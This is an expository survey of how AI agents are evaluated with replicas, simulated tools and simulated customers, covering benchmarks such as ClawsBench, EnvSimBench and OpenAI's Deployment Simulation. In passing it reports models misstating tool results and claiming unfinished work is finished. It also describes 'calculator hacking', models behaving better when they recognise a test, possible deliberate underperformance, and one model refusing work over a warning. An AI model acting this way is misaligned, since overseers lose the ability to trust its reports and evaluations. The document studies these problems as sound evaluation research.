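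One difference from the real services that clearly mattered was that the replicas displayed the warning "Authentication is disabled". GPT-5.4 refused to continue in 39 runs in a harness called OpenClaw, but in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, it continued despite the same warning. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of unsafe actions in OpenClaw, at 7%, partly because it had refused to do the work.

### Writing the copy from recordings

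In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the code for the replicas to avoid programming each one by hand. Their benchmark has 173 tasks involving personal accounts on services such as Slack, Instagram and Lark, a workplace app with chat and calendars.

The researchers first connected test accounts to the real tools, and people wrote valid calls for each one. A language model then altered these calls in ways that should make them fail, for example by leaving out a required field or combining two settings that contradict each other. They sent all the calls to the real tools and saved the responses. The failures are important because documentation often doesn't explain what a tool will reject.

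Next, a language model used the descriptions and recordings to write a Python program for each tool. The programs store the user's data as a tree, in which a user has calendars and each calendar has events. If the agent creates an event, the event will still be there when the agent checks later. The language model finishes its work on the tools before the test begins, and ordinary code produces the responses during the test.

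To measure fidelity, Wang and colleagues took 50 recorded calls to Lark's 14 tools, 25 of which had succeeded, and sent them to the copies. A language model judged whether each response indicated success. The copies agreed with the real tools on 47 of the 50 calls (94%). Copies written from the documentation alone, without recordings, agreed on only 29 (58%) and rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls.

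The 94% figure comes from only 50 calls, fewer than four per tool, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 98%. If some of those calls were among the recordings used to write the code, the figure overstates the copies' accuracy on new calls. The test also covers only Lark, so it doesn't show how accurate the copies of the other services are.

Like drift, these errors can add up over a long task. The copies accepted 23 of the 25 valid calls, or 92%. At that rate, ten independent calls in a row would all be accepted only about 43% of the time. The researchers restored the correct data before every call, which was a fair way to test the code's logic. But it meant the test couldn't show how errors build up in a real task, where a mistake in one call can affect later ones.

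Wang and colleagues also compared the text of the responses using four standard measures, each of which gives 1 for identical texts. TF-IDF gives extra weight to rare words, such as error codes. ROUGE measures how much of the real response appears in the copy's response, and BLEU measures how many of the copy's phrases appear in the real response. METEOR also counts synonyms as matches and takes word order into account. The copies scored about 0.74 on the first three measures and 0.87 on METEOR, while the copies written from documentation scored 0.21 to 0.32.

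These scores measure how similar the responses look, but not whether the differences are harmless. "Refunded $38" and "Refunded $380" are almost identical as text, but an agent that sees the second may try to get the money back. A different reference number lowers the score without affecting the task. A more informative check would be whether agents take the same next step after reading the real tool's response and the copy's.

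### What recordings leave out

A replica can match every recording and still be wrong about calls that nobody recorded. For example, the shop's payment company might block the fiftieth refund in an hour as possible fraud. If nobody made fifty refunds in an hour while recording, the replica will approve them all. Replay, as in DynamicMCPBench, returns an error for an unrecorded call, but a replica may return a plausible success, which makes the gap harder to notice. The replicas in *ClawsBench* also leave out delays, request limits, and other people using the service at the same time.

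In a real shop, a colleague might refund the same kettle while the agent is reading the refund policy, or the customer might write again to ask for a replacement. If the replica's data changes only when the agent acts, the test can't show whether the agent checks for such changes before it issues the refund. The designer can add these changes to a task, but has to decide when they happen.

Real services also change after they are recorded. *ClawsBench* made or refreshed its recordings in the second half of March 2026, within two weeks of testing the agents, so its comparison was up to date. A year later, the replicas will still pass all 328 tests even if the real services have changed, because the tests compare them with the old recordings. Checking whether the replicas are still accurate requires new recordings.

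Finally, the data in a replica is often too clean. A designer who invents 20 customers will probably give them 20 different names, but a real shop may have two customers called Maria Silva who bought the same kettle. *ClawsBench* mixes relevant records with irrelevant ones, and Wang and colleagues use some real social media posts with the users' names hidden.

Adding random clutter may not be enough. When Wang and colleagues added five irrelevant paragraphs to each task, accuracy fell for two of the five models tested and rose slightly for the other three. But most of the paragraphs were encyclopedia entries and similar text, which are much easier to ignore than a second person named Maria Silva.

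### Copies of websites

WebArena, released in 2023, is a well-known early benchmark built on copies of websites. It has 812 tasks on four sites that researchers can run on their own computers. GPT-4 solved 14.41% of the tasks and people solved 78.24%. The sites don't change, so researchers can repeat a test years later. But the sites have no pop-ups, cookie notices or slow pages, and an agent that does well on them may depend on their particular design.

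Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TIMEWARP*, test how much a website's design affects agents' scores. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions. Most versions imitate the web design of a particular period, using old pages saved by the Internet Archive. For example, one early version has its search box at the bottom of the page, and a modern one has pop-up advertisements. The articles, products and 231 goals stay the same, so a difference in scores between versions comes from the design.

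One model, Qwen-3 VL 8B, solved between 2.6% and 21.4% of the tasks, depending on the version, when it worked from screenshots with labels on the clickable parts, and between 20.4% and 27.8% when it read the pages' code. The pages' appearance had probably changed more than their code. Testing on a single version could therefore give very misleading results for an agent that relies on screenshots.

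Training on one version can make the problem worse. The table shows success rates for another small model, Qwen-3 4B, on three of the designs.

| Training | Oldest design | Modern design | Sixth design |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Oldest design only | 23.0% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| First five designs | 31.7% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on the oldest design barely improved the score on that design and roughly halved the score on the modern one. Training on five designs also improved the score on the unseen sixth. Some of that improvement may come from the number of training examples rather than their variety. The models in the study had at most 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better on unfamiliar designs.

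In *WebForge*, Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) say their system is the first to make web tests realistic, reproducible and easy to produce in large numbers. One AI agent plans a task, a second builds a website for it, and a third repairs faults and adds pop-ups, cookie notices and delays. A fourth follows the planned solution in a browser to check that it works. One task is to book a wedding venue on a Saturday in May when the price is low and the white roses are in bloom, which requires reading both a coloured price calendar and a chart of flowering times.

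There is good evidence that the websites are reproducible, since each is a set of files that anyone can open in a browser, with no outside service that could change. Without any human annotation, the system generated 1,260 tasks, of which 934 passed the final check.

Some of the 934 tasks may still be broken. Between them, the 14 model setups solved 827, so those tasks are very likely possible. No setup solved the other 107, and 15 of these were at the easiest level, where the setups solved 73.9% of tasks on average. A person should check those 15 first, since an easy task that every setup fails may have a fault.

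The claim of realism has much less support. Yuan and colleagues didn't formally compare scores on their sites with scores on real ones. They point out that Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a GPT-5 model ranked in the same order on their benchmark and on a separate benchmark of web tasks. But three models would rank in the same order by chance one time in six, and the two benchmarks used different GPT-5 models. They also measured how many tasks would pass the final check without the repair stage, but that test doesn't show whether the pop-ups and delays make the agents' scores more realistic.

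The sites also have no server. They can store a shopping cart in the browser, but they can't represent two people editing the same document or a flight selling out during a booking. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge these limits. WebForge shows that AI systems can produce repeatable web tests in large numbers, but it is still unclear how well the scores predict performance on the real web.

### The software around the model

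Even with a perfect replica, the score depends on the harness. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved seven benchmarks into a shared harness while keeping their tasks and rules for success. The table compares some of the new scores with those reported for the original setups.

| Benchmark | Model | Original setup | Shared harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
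| τ-bench, retail | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1% | 45.6% |
| AgentBench, database | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.7% | 63.3% |

On AgentBench, GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to have improved because the shared harness read its tool calls more reliably. On τ-bench, the two models changed places, which is surprising because GPT-4o is newer and generally stronger. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's longer outputs delayed tool calls or caused formatting errors. If so, the shared harness didn't suit GPT-4o. Using the same harness for every model makes a comparison easier to repeat, but doesn't necessarily make it fair. The original scores also come from earlier reports, so other differences between the tests may have contributed to the changes.

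Zhu and colleagues then kept the harness fixed and changed the environment. On two benchmarks that require web research, they compared live access with a set of saved pages.

| Benchmark | Model | Live web | Saved pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Web Search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5% | 59.0% |
| BFCL Web Search | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| MultiAgentBench Research | Llama 3.1 70B | 26.3% | 33.3% |
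| MultiAgentBench Research | GPT-4o mini | 30.6% | 68.3% |

All four scores were higher with saved pages, but by very different amounts. On the first benchmark, Gemini's lead over Qwen shrank from 46.5 points to 19.5. On the second, GPT-4o mini's lead over Llama grew from 4.3 points to 35.0. The choice of environment could therefore change someone's decision about whether the better model is worth a higher price.

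Part of the reason is that some live pages had disappeared, blocked the agent or contained mostly advertisements. But the saved pages were also easier to search, because the researchers had collected them from the benchmarks' official sources and checked them by hand, leaving fewer bad pages to sort through. Zhu and colleagues therefore warn that the differences don't isolate the effect of an unstable web.

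The instructions in the harness can matter as much as the environment. In *ClawsBench*, adding guides to the five services and a list of working rules raised the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-5.4 completed from 1% to 53% in the OpenClaw harness, and from 30% to 59% in Codex. The designers had improved these instructions on the same tasks, so the benefit may be smaller on new ones. The shop should still test its refund agent with the harness and instructions it will use, and repeat the test if either changes.

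## Can a language model play the tools and the users?

Someone has to write and check a replica of a tool before an agent can use it. A language model can imitate the tool immediately from little more than a description, and it can also play the customer. Both uses save the designer a lot of work, but the agent's score then depends partly on what another model makes up.

### How a model imitates a tool

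With a model-simulated tool, a language model writes a plausible response to each of the agent's calls. The approach goes back to ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023. Yao and colleagues say it focuses on the safety risks that arise when agents use tools incorrectly. Simulation suits this purpose because a tester can check whether an agent would empty a customer's account without risking a real one.

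Suppose the designer of the kitchenware shop's test uses a language model to simulate the order database. The agent looks up order 4471, and the model, which has no order records, invents a kettle that cost $52. The agent refunds $52. Later the model may report that the order is still fully paid, or give a different city for the customer than it did before. The designer can prevent some of these inventions by putting the order's details in the model's instructions, but the model still has to keep track of every change.

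### How often do simulated tools get it wrong?

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having models imitate programs whose correct behavior was known. The programs were small copies of services, such as a fund manager's records or a login system. An agent called them, and the researchers recorded each response and the program's data before and after the call. They selected 400 calls from 167 programs.

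Seven models received a tool call, the tool's code and the data as it stood before the call. They had to predict the tool's response and list every change to the data. Feedback Match is the share of predicted responses that are identical to the tool's actual response. Config Match is the share of calls for which the predicted changes produce exactly the right data.

| Changes the call makes to the data | Config Match, lowest to highest model |
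|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% |
| 2 | 8–28% |
| 3 | 24–36% |
| 4 | 6–30% |
| 5 | 0–4% |
| 6 | 0–8% |
| 7 to 12 | 4–28% |

The models' overall Config Match was between 32.5% and 42.3%, but this average depends on the mix of calls, and a quarter of them changed nothing. On calls that changed something, the models scored only 10% to 23%. Letting them reason before answering raised this range only to 19–25%. The partial recovery in the last row comes from repetitive changes, such as blocking ten consecutive days in a calendar, which are easier to predict than five unrelated changes.

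Some of the mistakes are surprising because the models had been given the correct information. One call added three wildlife sightings made more than eleven days apart. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates from the same minute, and three other models rejected them for invalid latitudes, although the latitudes were valid. Another call asked for an analysis of Toyota's shares, and DeepSeek-V3.2 also returned a complete analysis of Sony's. When a call marked a task as completed, the same model responded that the task was already complete, although the data it had just received listed it as in progress.

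An agent often can't notice such errors. In calls with at least three changes, when four of the models got the data wrong, they still gave exactly the right response 50–64% of the time. For example, the agent would see "refund issued" and continue, and problems would appear only when a later call depended on the missing refund.

Config Match is a harsh measure, though. Some calls store the current time, which a model can't predict exactly. In one example, Qwen3.5 identified all five changes correctly but failed because its time was 34 seconds off. Such values appeared in 23–28% of the failures on calls with at least three changes, so they don't explain most of those failures. GPT-5.4 got 48 of the 250 calls with three or more changes right (19%), and counting every failure that involved such a value as correct would raise that to only about 42%.

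It is unclear how well these results carry over to a real evaluation. A simulated tool normally only has to write a believable response, which is easier than listing every change. But the models in the study had the tool's code and a complete, correct copy of the data for every call. A designer who has both can run the code instead, which makes the tool a replica. Simulating a tool with a language model is most useful when nobody has the code, and the model then has less information than it had in the study. A small model that Liu and colleagues trained for this job reached 45.3%, only slightly better than the best general model. For now, language models look much safer for simulating tools that look up data than tools that change it.

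### Replaying real conversations

A simulation can start from a real situation instead of an invented one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced Deployment Simulation, a way to estimate how often a new model will misbehave after release. The software takes real conversations with an older model, cuts each one off after a message from the user, and has the new model write the next response. A grader model checks the response for unwanted behavior. If 20 of 100,000 responses misstate what a tool returned, the forecast for the released model is 20 per 100,000. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations to test the forecast.

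In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying information removed. They tracked 20 behaviors. Eleven involve harmful content or harmful treatment of the user, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine include the model misstating a tool's results, claiming that unfinished work is finished, and remarking in its reasoning that it is being evaluated.

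For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. On 20 April, after the release, they registered new forecasts from a more realistic version of the simulation. Nobody on the team had looked at the real results yet, so they couldn't have adjusted the forecasts to fit. But the published results use these later forecasts, not the ones registered before the release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective.

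Across all these releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast was about 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast for misstating tool results was much better, at 198 per 100,000 against a real rate of 207, even though the rate for GPT-5.2 had been only 65.

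A forecast is useful only if it beats simpler guesses, such as that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation was closer than that guess on 11 of the 20 behaviors but no better on average. It was closer on 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most want to know about those behaviors, but nobody can tell before the release which ones they will be.

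The simulation also did better than OpenAI's set of challenging prompts, which are real requests that made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the rate of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12, and the challenging prompts in 7. This makes sense, because the challenging prompts show how a model responds to hard requests but not how often people send them.

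To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on conversations from its own deployment. Because these users' messages came from the right period, any remaining error had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors remained. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so changes in what people asked mattered less than differences between the simulated and real systems. The researchers mainly suspect the software that generated the responses, which differed from ChatGPT's. They have since replaced it.

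Even a perfect simulation would miss rare behavior. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. The method also simulates only one response at a time, so it can't show how a user would react to a bad answer. The conversations came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and none had attached files.

### Four aids for simulating a coding agent's tools

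Coding agents are harder to simulate because one job can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, run programs and contact other services. An unreleased model with access to the live systems could cause the very damage that the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools for GPT-5.5, using about 120,000 records of its employees' work with coding agents. The simulator had four aids:

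- **The original record.** If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result. It can also reproduce temporary failures, such as a lost connection.
- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator has a copy of the project's files in an isolated container. If the agent runs a command that doesn't need the network, the simulator can run it there and return the real output.
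- **A database of other tool calls.** The simulator can look up how a tool responded in other conversations and imitate the format.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a service contains now, but can't change it.

With these aids, the simulator combines replay, a working copy of the files and live reading, and a language model fills in the rest. Ordinary software keeps track of changes to the files, so the model avoids much of the work that models did badly in EnvSimBench.

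To measure realism, the researchers showed a judging model the start of a job and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. A judge that couldn't tell the difference would pick it 50% of the time. Each aid helped on its own, and the benefits added up.

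This is impressive, but it doesn't prove that an agent behaves the same way in the simulation as in real use. The judge was based on GPT-5.4, which also simulated the tools, so it may miss mistakes that it would make itself. A stronger judge might catch more of them.

Comparing one pair at a time also can't reveal a difference in how often something happens. Suppose one real job in fifty includes a service failure, but the simulator never produces one. A judge that always identified the real job when it included a failure would still have to guess in the other 98% of pairs, so it would pick the simulated job as real 49% of the time. The simulator would seem almost perfectly realistic, even though tests run in it would never show how the agent handles a service failure. This matters because unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behavior, according to Williams and colleagues.

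In this experiment, the real versions came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5, which was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most of the categories OpenAI tested in the simulation. The judge still performed close to chance, so it evidently isn't sensitive to differences of this kind.

Comparing the rates of misbehavior directly is a better check. When GPT-5.4 worked with the simulated tools, its rates were about the same as in its real work, within the margin of error. But this is the easiest case for the simulator, because the same model tends to make the same calls, and the simulator can then take the answers from the original record. The record is less helpful when a new model makes different calls. The researchers published forecasts for GPT-5.5 on these coding jobs but didn't compare them with its behavior after release.

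### Who has the data?

Only the company that runs a model has recent conversations with it, so outside researchers can't repeat the main experiment. Williams and colleagues tried using WildChat instead, a public collection of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Predictions of which of two models would misbehave less were still right in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50%.

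Outside researchers also can't usually read a model's full reasoning, which the graders used to detect misalignment. The WildChat experiment tested only chat, and for coding agents researchers would need project files and records of tool calls too. The kitchenware shop does have its own old emails and order records, so it could replay last year's refund requests with a new model. But if it had 3,000 requests, a mistake that happens once in 3,000 would probably appear only once or not at all.

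### Does the model know it is a test?

A model may act differently if it realises that it is taking a test and nobody will receive the refund. This recognition, whether stated or measurable, is called evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured it by giving records of GPT-5.2's work to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asking whether each came from real use or an evaluation. The copy labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with between 98.9% and 100% for traditional tests. It seems to have recognised most of the traditional tests by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

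A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. The researchers therefore also had a monitor read GPT-5.2's reasoning and rate, from 0 to 100, how much any thoughts about the oversight process had affected its decisions.

| Source of the record | Labelled as an evaluation | Average effect on decisions (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.08 |
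| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.05 |
| Tests for secretly working against instructions | 100% | 50.5 |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 72.7 |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 100% | 9.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0.25 |

The model recognised the mathematics test as easily as the tests for cheating, but this hardly affected what it did. It has to work out the answer to a mathematics problem whether or not it is being tested. A test of conduct measures what a model chooses to do, and a model that suspects a test can choose to behave well. If the shop's refund agent recognises a test, it may admit every mistake to the customer, and the owner will learn little about whether it does so on an ordinary day. But recognising the test doesn't help the agent work out whether a kettle delivered 31 days ago qualifies for a refund.

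The difference isn't absolute. A model could deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous skill, and the 9.5 for SWE-bench suggests that thoughts about the grader have some effect on coding too. The monitor also covers only the model's written reasoning, so it can miss unstated awareness.

The close match between 5.4% and 5.1% also comes from chat conversations, not from the coding jobs with simulated tools. A simulated tool can introduce signs of its own, like the notice in *ClawsBench*'s replicas that authentication was disabled. A designer measuring how honest or careful an agent is should look for such signs before running the test.

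### Simulated customers in τ-bench

The simulated customer can also reveal the answer to a test or make the test too easy. Researchers have studied this mostly with τ-bench, which has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. In the original version, GPT-4 plays the customer and ends the conversation by sending a stop signal. In one airline task, the customer wants to change a basic economy ticket. The airline's policy forbids this, so the agent has to refuse and suggest cancelling the flight and booking another.

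Each task must have a single correct result, but if the instruction doesn't specify which card should receive a refund, the simulated customer may choose a different one each time. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each draft, read the conversation and rewrote the instruction until they found no more ambiguity. They ran every shop task more than 40 times and examined the tasks with low success rates.

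The simulated customer words the same request differently in each attempt, which makes it useful for testing reliability. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt but fewer than 25% on all eight attempts. The drawback is that, unlike many real customers, every simulated customer knows exactly what they want and has the details ready.

### Thirty-one simulators and 451 people

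Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with people. They recruited 451 adults in the United States to role-play customers, with three people for each of the 165 tasks, and gave them the same kind of instructions a simulated customer gets. They also ran the tasks with 31 language models as customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

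The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with human customers. It did better when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, and the highest rate, 77.8%, overstated its success with people by about 14 points. With four models specially trained to imitate users or sound human, it succeeded less than 63.6% of the time. The researchers attribute these lower rates to the four models' trouble following complex instructions, not to greater realism.

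The researchers also combined six measures into an index of how closely a simulator resembles people. Four cover how the simulator writes, shares information, asks questions and reacts when things go wrong. The other two cover the agent's success rate and the ratings the simulator gives the agent afterwards. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

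Across the conversations, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was about three times as likely to include a polite phrase. For example, one person who wanted to return an air purifier gave their details as "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later answered a question about the order with "I am not sure". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave its name and postcode in a full sentence, volunteered that it had forgotten the order number, and thanked the agent at the end. It needed three turns, compared with the person's eight.

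Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers put the agent in "easy mode". This is probably right, but the people playing customers may also have failed some tasks because they forgot details from a page of instructions, such as which item to return. A real customer would already know this. On the other hand, the researchers used a language model to remove conversations in which people had role-played badly, which may have raised the success rate with people. We don't know the net effect.

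People also often disagreed with τ-bench's grader. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations the grader failed, and thought the agent had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those the grader passed. A pass on τ-bench therefore doesn't show that the customer was satisfied. The people may sometimes have been wrong, since a customer can't see whether the agent changed the wrong record. Simulated customers can't replace people's ratings either, because they rated the agent too highly. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the agent seemed were too high by 55% of the scale.

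The researchers tried to fix this by instructing the simulator to behave more like a person. On 50 tasks, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, which was closer to how people behaved, but it expressed uncertainty twice as often as they did, and its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Better instructions might still work, but fixing one difference from people can make another worse.

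### Which customers does the simulator resemble?

For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play customers in 18 of the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the 18, the researchers first ran each shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks at each level of success from 0% to 100%.

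This choice of tasks set the average success rate with the simulated customer at 50%. With people in the United States it was 45.2%, so the simulation was about five points too optimistic overall. The difference is small because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On tasks the agent never solved with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks it solved 60% of the time with the simulated customer, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. The average error across the levels was 15.1 points.

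Chance may account for part of the error on the hardest tasks. If the agent solves a task 30% of the time, it will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time. The agent probably had bad luck on some tasks at the 0% level, and those tasks would have looked easier in another five runs with the same simulator. Chance can't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because the agent averaged about 68% on all the shop tasks, so we would expect its score on those tasks to rise, if anything. But each level has only three tasks, so chance could still have played a part.

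The errors also depended on who the customer was. In the United States, the simulation's average error was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap in success grew to almost 19 points, although that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Success rates for young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries weren't statistically significant.

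A shop that tested its agent only with simulated customers would get one success rate and wouldn't learn that some of its customers were getting worse service. It could also misjudge what causes failures. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and judged who had caused each failure. With simulated customers, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the conversations and the customer alone in 40.0%. With people, those figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. An agent that is good at clearing up misunderstandings would therefore have more chances to show it with people.

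The choice of simulator also affects the score. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This difference of nearly nine points is large enough to reverse many comparisons between agents tested with different simulators.

### Following the script or resembling a person

A simulated customer can do exactly what the designer asked and still be unrealistic. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) use "functional fidelity" to mean how well a simulator follows its instructions, and don't try to measure how human it seems. They tested seven simulators on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, involving a phone company and a bank as well as the shop and airline. With GPT-5.5 always as the agent, the average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the simulator.

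Claude Opus 4.8 turned each customer's instructions into a short list of criteria, and another model reviewed the list. Opus then checked whether the simulator had met the criteria. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulator had failed at least one criterion, most often by giving information too early. One simulated customer of the phone company opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002", although its instructions told it to wait for the agent to ask.

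This mistake is hard to detect from the agent's score. When it occurred, the success rate was only about four points lower on average, and in many comparisons it was higher. But in successful conversations with the mistake, the agent made about one fewer tool call, so it had passed an easier test. When the simulator instead departed from the customer's goal, for example by giving up early, the success rate fell by about 52 points. In another successful conversation, the simulator claimed to have switched off airplane mode on its phone but never did.

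These figures depend heavily on Opus, which both wrote and applied the criteria. The researchers also used a program to check whether the simulated phone customers had carried out the actions their tasks required. In 54 conversations they hadn't, yet in 23 of those Opus had judged that the simulator met every criterion. So the real share of conversations with a mistake may be higher than Opus found. The figures also come from only one attempt per task.

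The two kinds of fidelity can conflict. A real customer might forget which kettle they bought, lose patience and leave. A simulator that did this would be lifelike but would ruin a task that requires the customer to stay until the refund arrives. Following the script matters more when the designer wants to compare two agents under the same conditions. An owner who wants to predict how the agent will do with real customers needs a simulator that resembles them, including their mistakes.

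### When are simulated customers good enough?

The best argument for simulated customers is that people are too slow for most of the tests a designer needs to run. Seshadri and colleagues expected participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that rate, running the 165 tasks once would take about 26 hours, and measuring pass^8 for one agent would take about 200. In UserProxyBench, a simulated customer based on the open model Gemma-31B cost less than two cents per conversation. It scored almost as well at following instructions as the best simulator, which cost about three times as much. With a simulator, a designer can test a change to the agent overnight and repeat the test next month with the same simulator and instructions.

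Zhou and colleagues defend simulation for this kind of quick, repeatable comparison, despite the errors they found. A simulator that raises every agent's score by ten points doesn't change which one is best, but it may raise some scores more than others. Suppose one refund agent asks for the order number when the customer forgets it, and another gives up. If the simulated customer always supplies the number at the start, both agents will get the same score. Neither study with people can show how often this happens, because each used only one agent.

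Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest comparing many agents with simulated customers, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the ranking holds. The shop could use simulated customers to choose the best two of ten versions of its refund agent. It could then ask a few dozen people of different ages and backgrounds to play customers, or let some real customers try the agents, as Anthropic did in its shopkeeping experiment, Project Vend. If the ranking of the two agents reverses, the owner should trust the results from people, provided there are enough conversations to rule out luck.

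## Do live and simulated tests of the same job agree?

Agents on τ-bench did better with most simulated customers than with people. When the whole job is simulated, including its tools, an agent's results may also differ from those it would get in the real world. A simulation can match the real job in some respects but not others, so whether the two agree depends on what is being compared.

### The same score, ranking or failures

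Suppose the kitchenware shop's designer gives two refund agents the same 100 requests, first on replicas and then with the live tools. The first agent gets 90 right on the replicas and 80 live. The second gets 80 and 70. The scores disagree, but the ranking is the same. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, borrow a definition from robotics for the difference:

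gap = score in the simulation − score in the real environment

Both agents score 10 points lower in live tests than in simulation, so their ranking stays the same. The same is true when a simulated customer makes every agent's job equally easy. But if the first agent's gap were 25 points and the second's still 10, their live scores would be 65 and 70, and the agent with the higher simulated score would be the worse one live.

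The two tests can also produce the same score when the agent fails different requests in each. An agent might get 90 of 100 requests right in both tests, but fail ten requests that lack an order number when it uses the replicas, and ten refunds above $100 when it uses the live tools. The tests then give different results for 20 of the 100 requests, although the gap between their scores is zero.

An owner who wants to know how many refunds will go wrong needs the live and simulated tests to agree on scores. Someone choosing between two agents only needs them to agree on the ranking. A developer who reads failed attempts to find out what to fix, or an owner deciding which requests to send to a manager, needs both tests to produce the same failures. This is the hardest agreement to achieve, because tests that agree on every request also agree on the scores and the ranking.

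### Chores on copied and real websites

*WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on tedious web work, such as adding up the comments on a forum's top 40 posts. Its 532 tasks use WebArena's copied websites because product lists and review counts on real sites change too often for reliable grading. The paper also tested three models on 70 chores written for real websites. The models are old now, but the comparison is still useful as a study of the method.

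| Model | Copied sites (532 tasks) | Real sites (70 tasks) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 31.4% | 16.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 24.3% | 12.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.7% | −2.3 points |

The models rank in the same order on simulated and real sites, but their scores differ. Gemini and GPT-5 each scored about a third lower on the real sites, while GPT-4o scored slightly higher. GPT-5 finished almost half of the chores on the simulated sites, so its score there overstated how well it would do on real ones.

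Even the evidence that the two kinds of test rank the models in the same order is partly weak. GPT-5 solved 22 of the 70 real tasks and Gemini solved 17. Each score has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of more than 5 percentage points. If the two scores are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of about 7.6 points, which is larger than the 7-point difference. The uncertainty may be somewhat smaller because both models attempted the same tasks, but it would take more than 300 tasks to make a 7-point lead reasonably convincing. GPT-4o's last place is much more certain, since it solved only four tasks.

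The lower scores on real sites also don't measure what the copies leave out, because the two sets contain different tasks. On the copied sites, GPT-5's score ranged from 35.4% on tasks that involve several sites to 61.4% on managing an online shop, so a different mix of tasks could produce a 17-point drop even if the copies were perfect. However, many of the real sites blocked the agents, and some changed their content, which made the results hard to verify. Copies can shut out agents too. Miyai and colleagues couldn't test OpenAI's Operator because it failed to make a secure connection to the copied sites. A better comparison would use the same tasks on a site and on a fresh copy of it.

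### A vending business, simulated and real

The company Andon Labs has tested one job both live and in simulation. In the simulated test, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents run a vending machine. Each agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, finds products, orders them from wholesalers by email and sets the prices. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies, using real information about their products.

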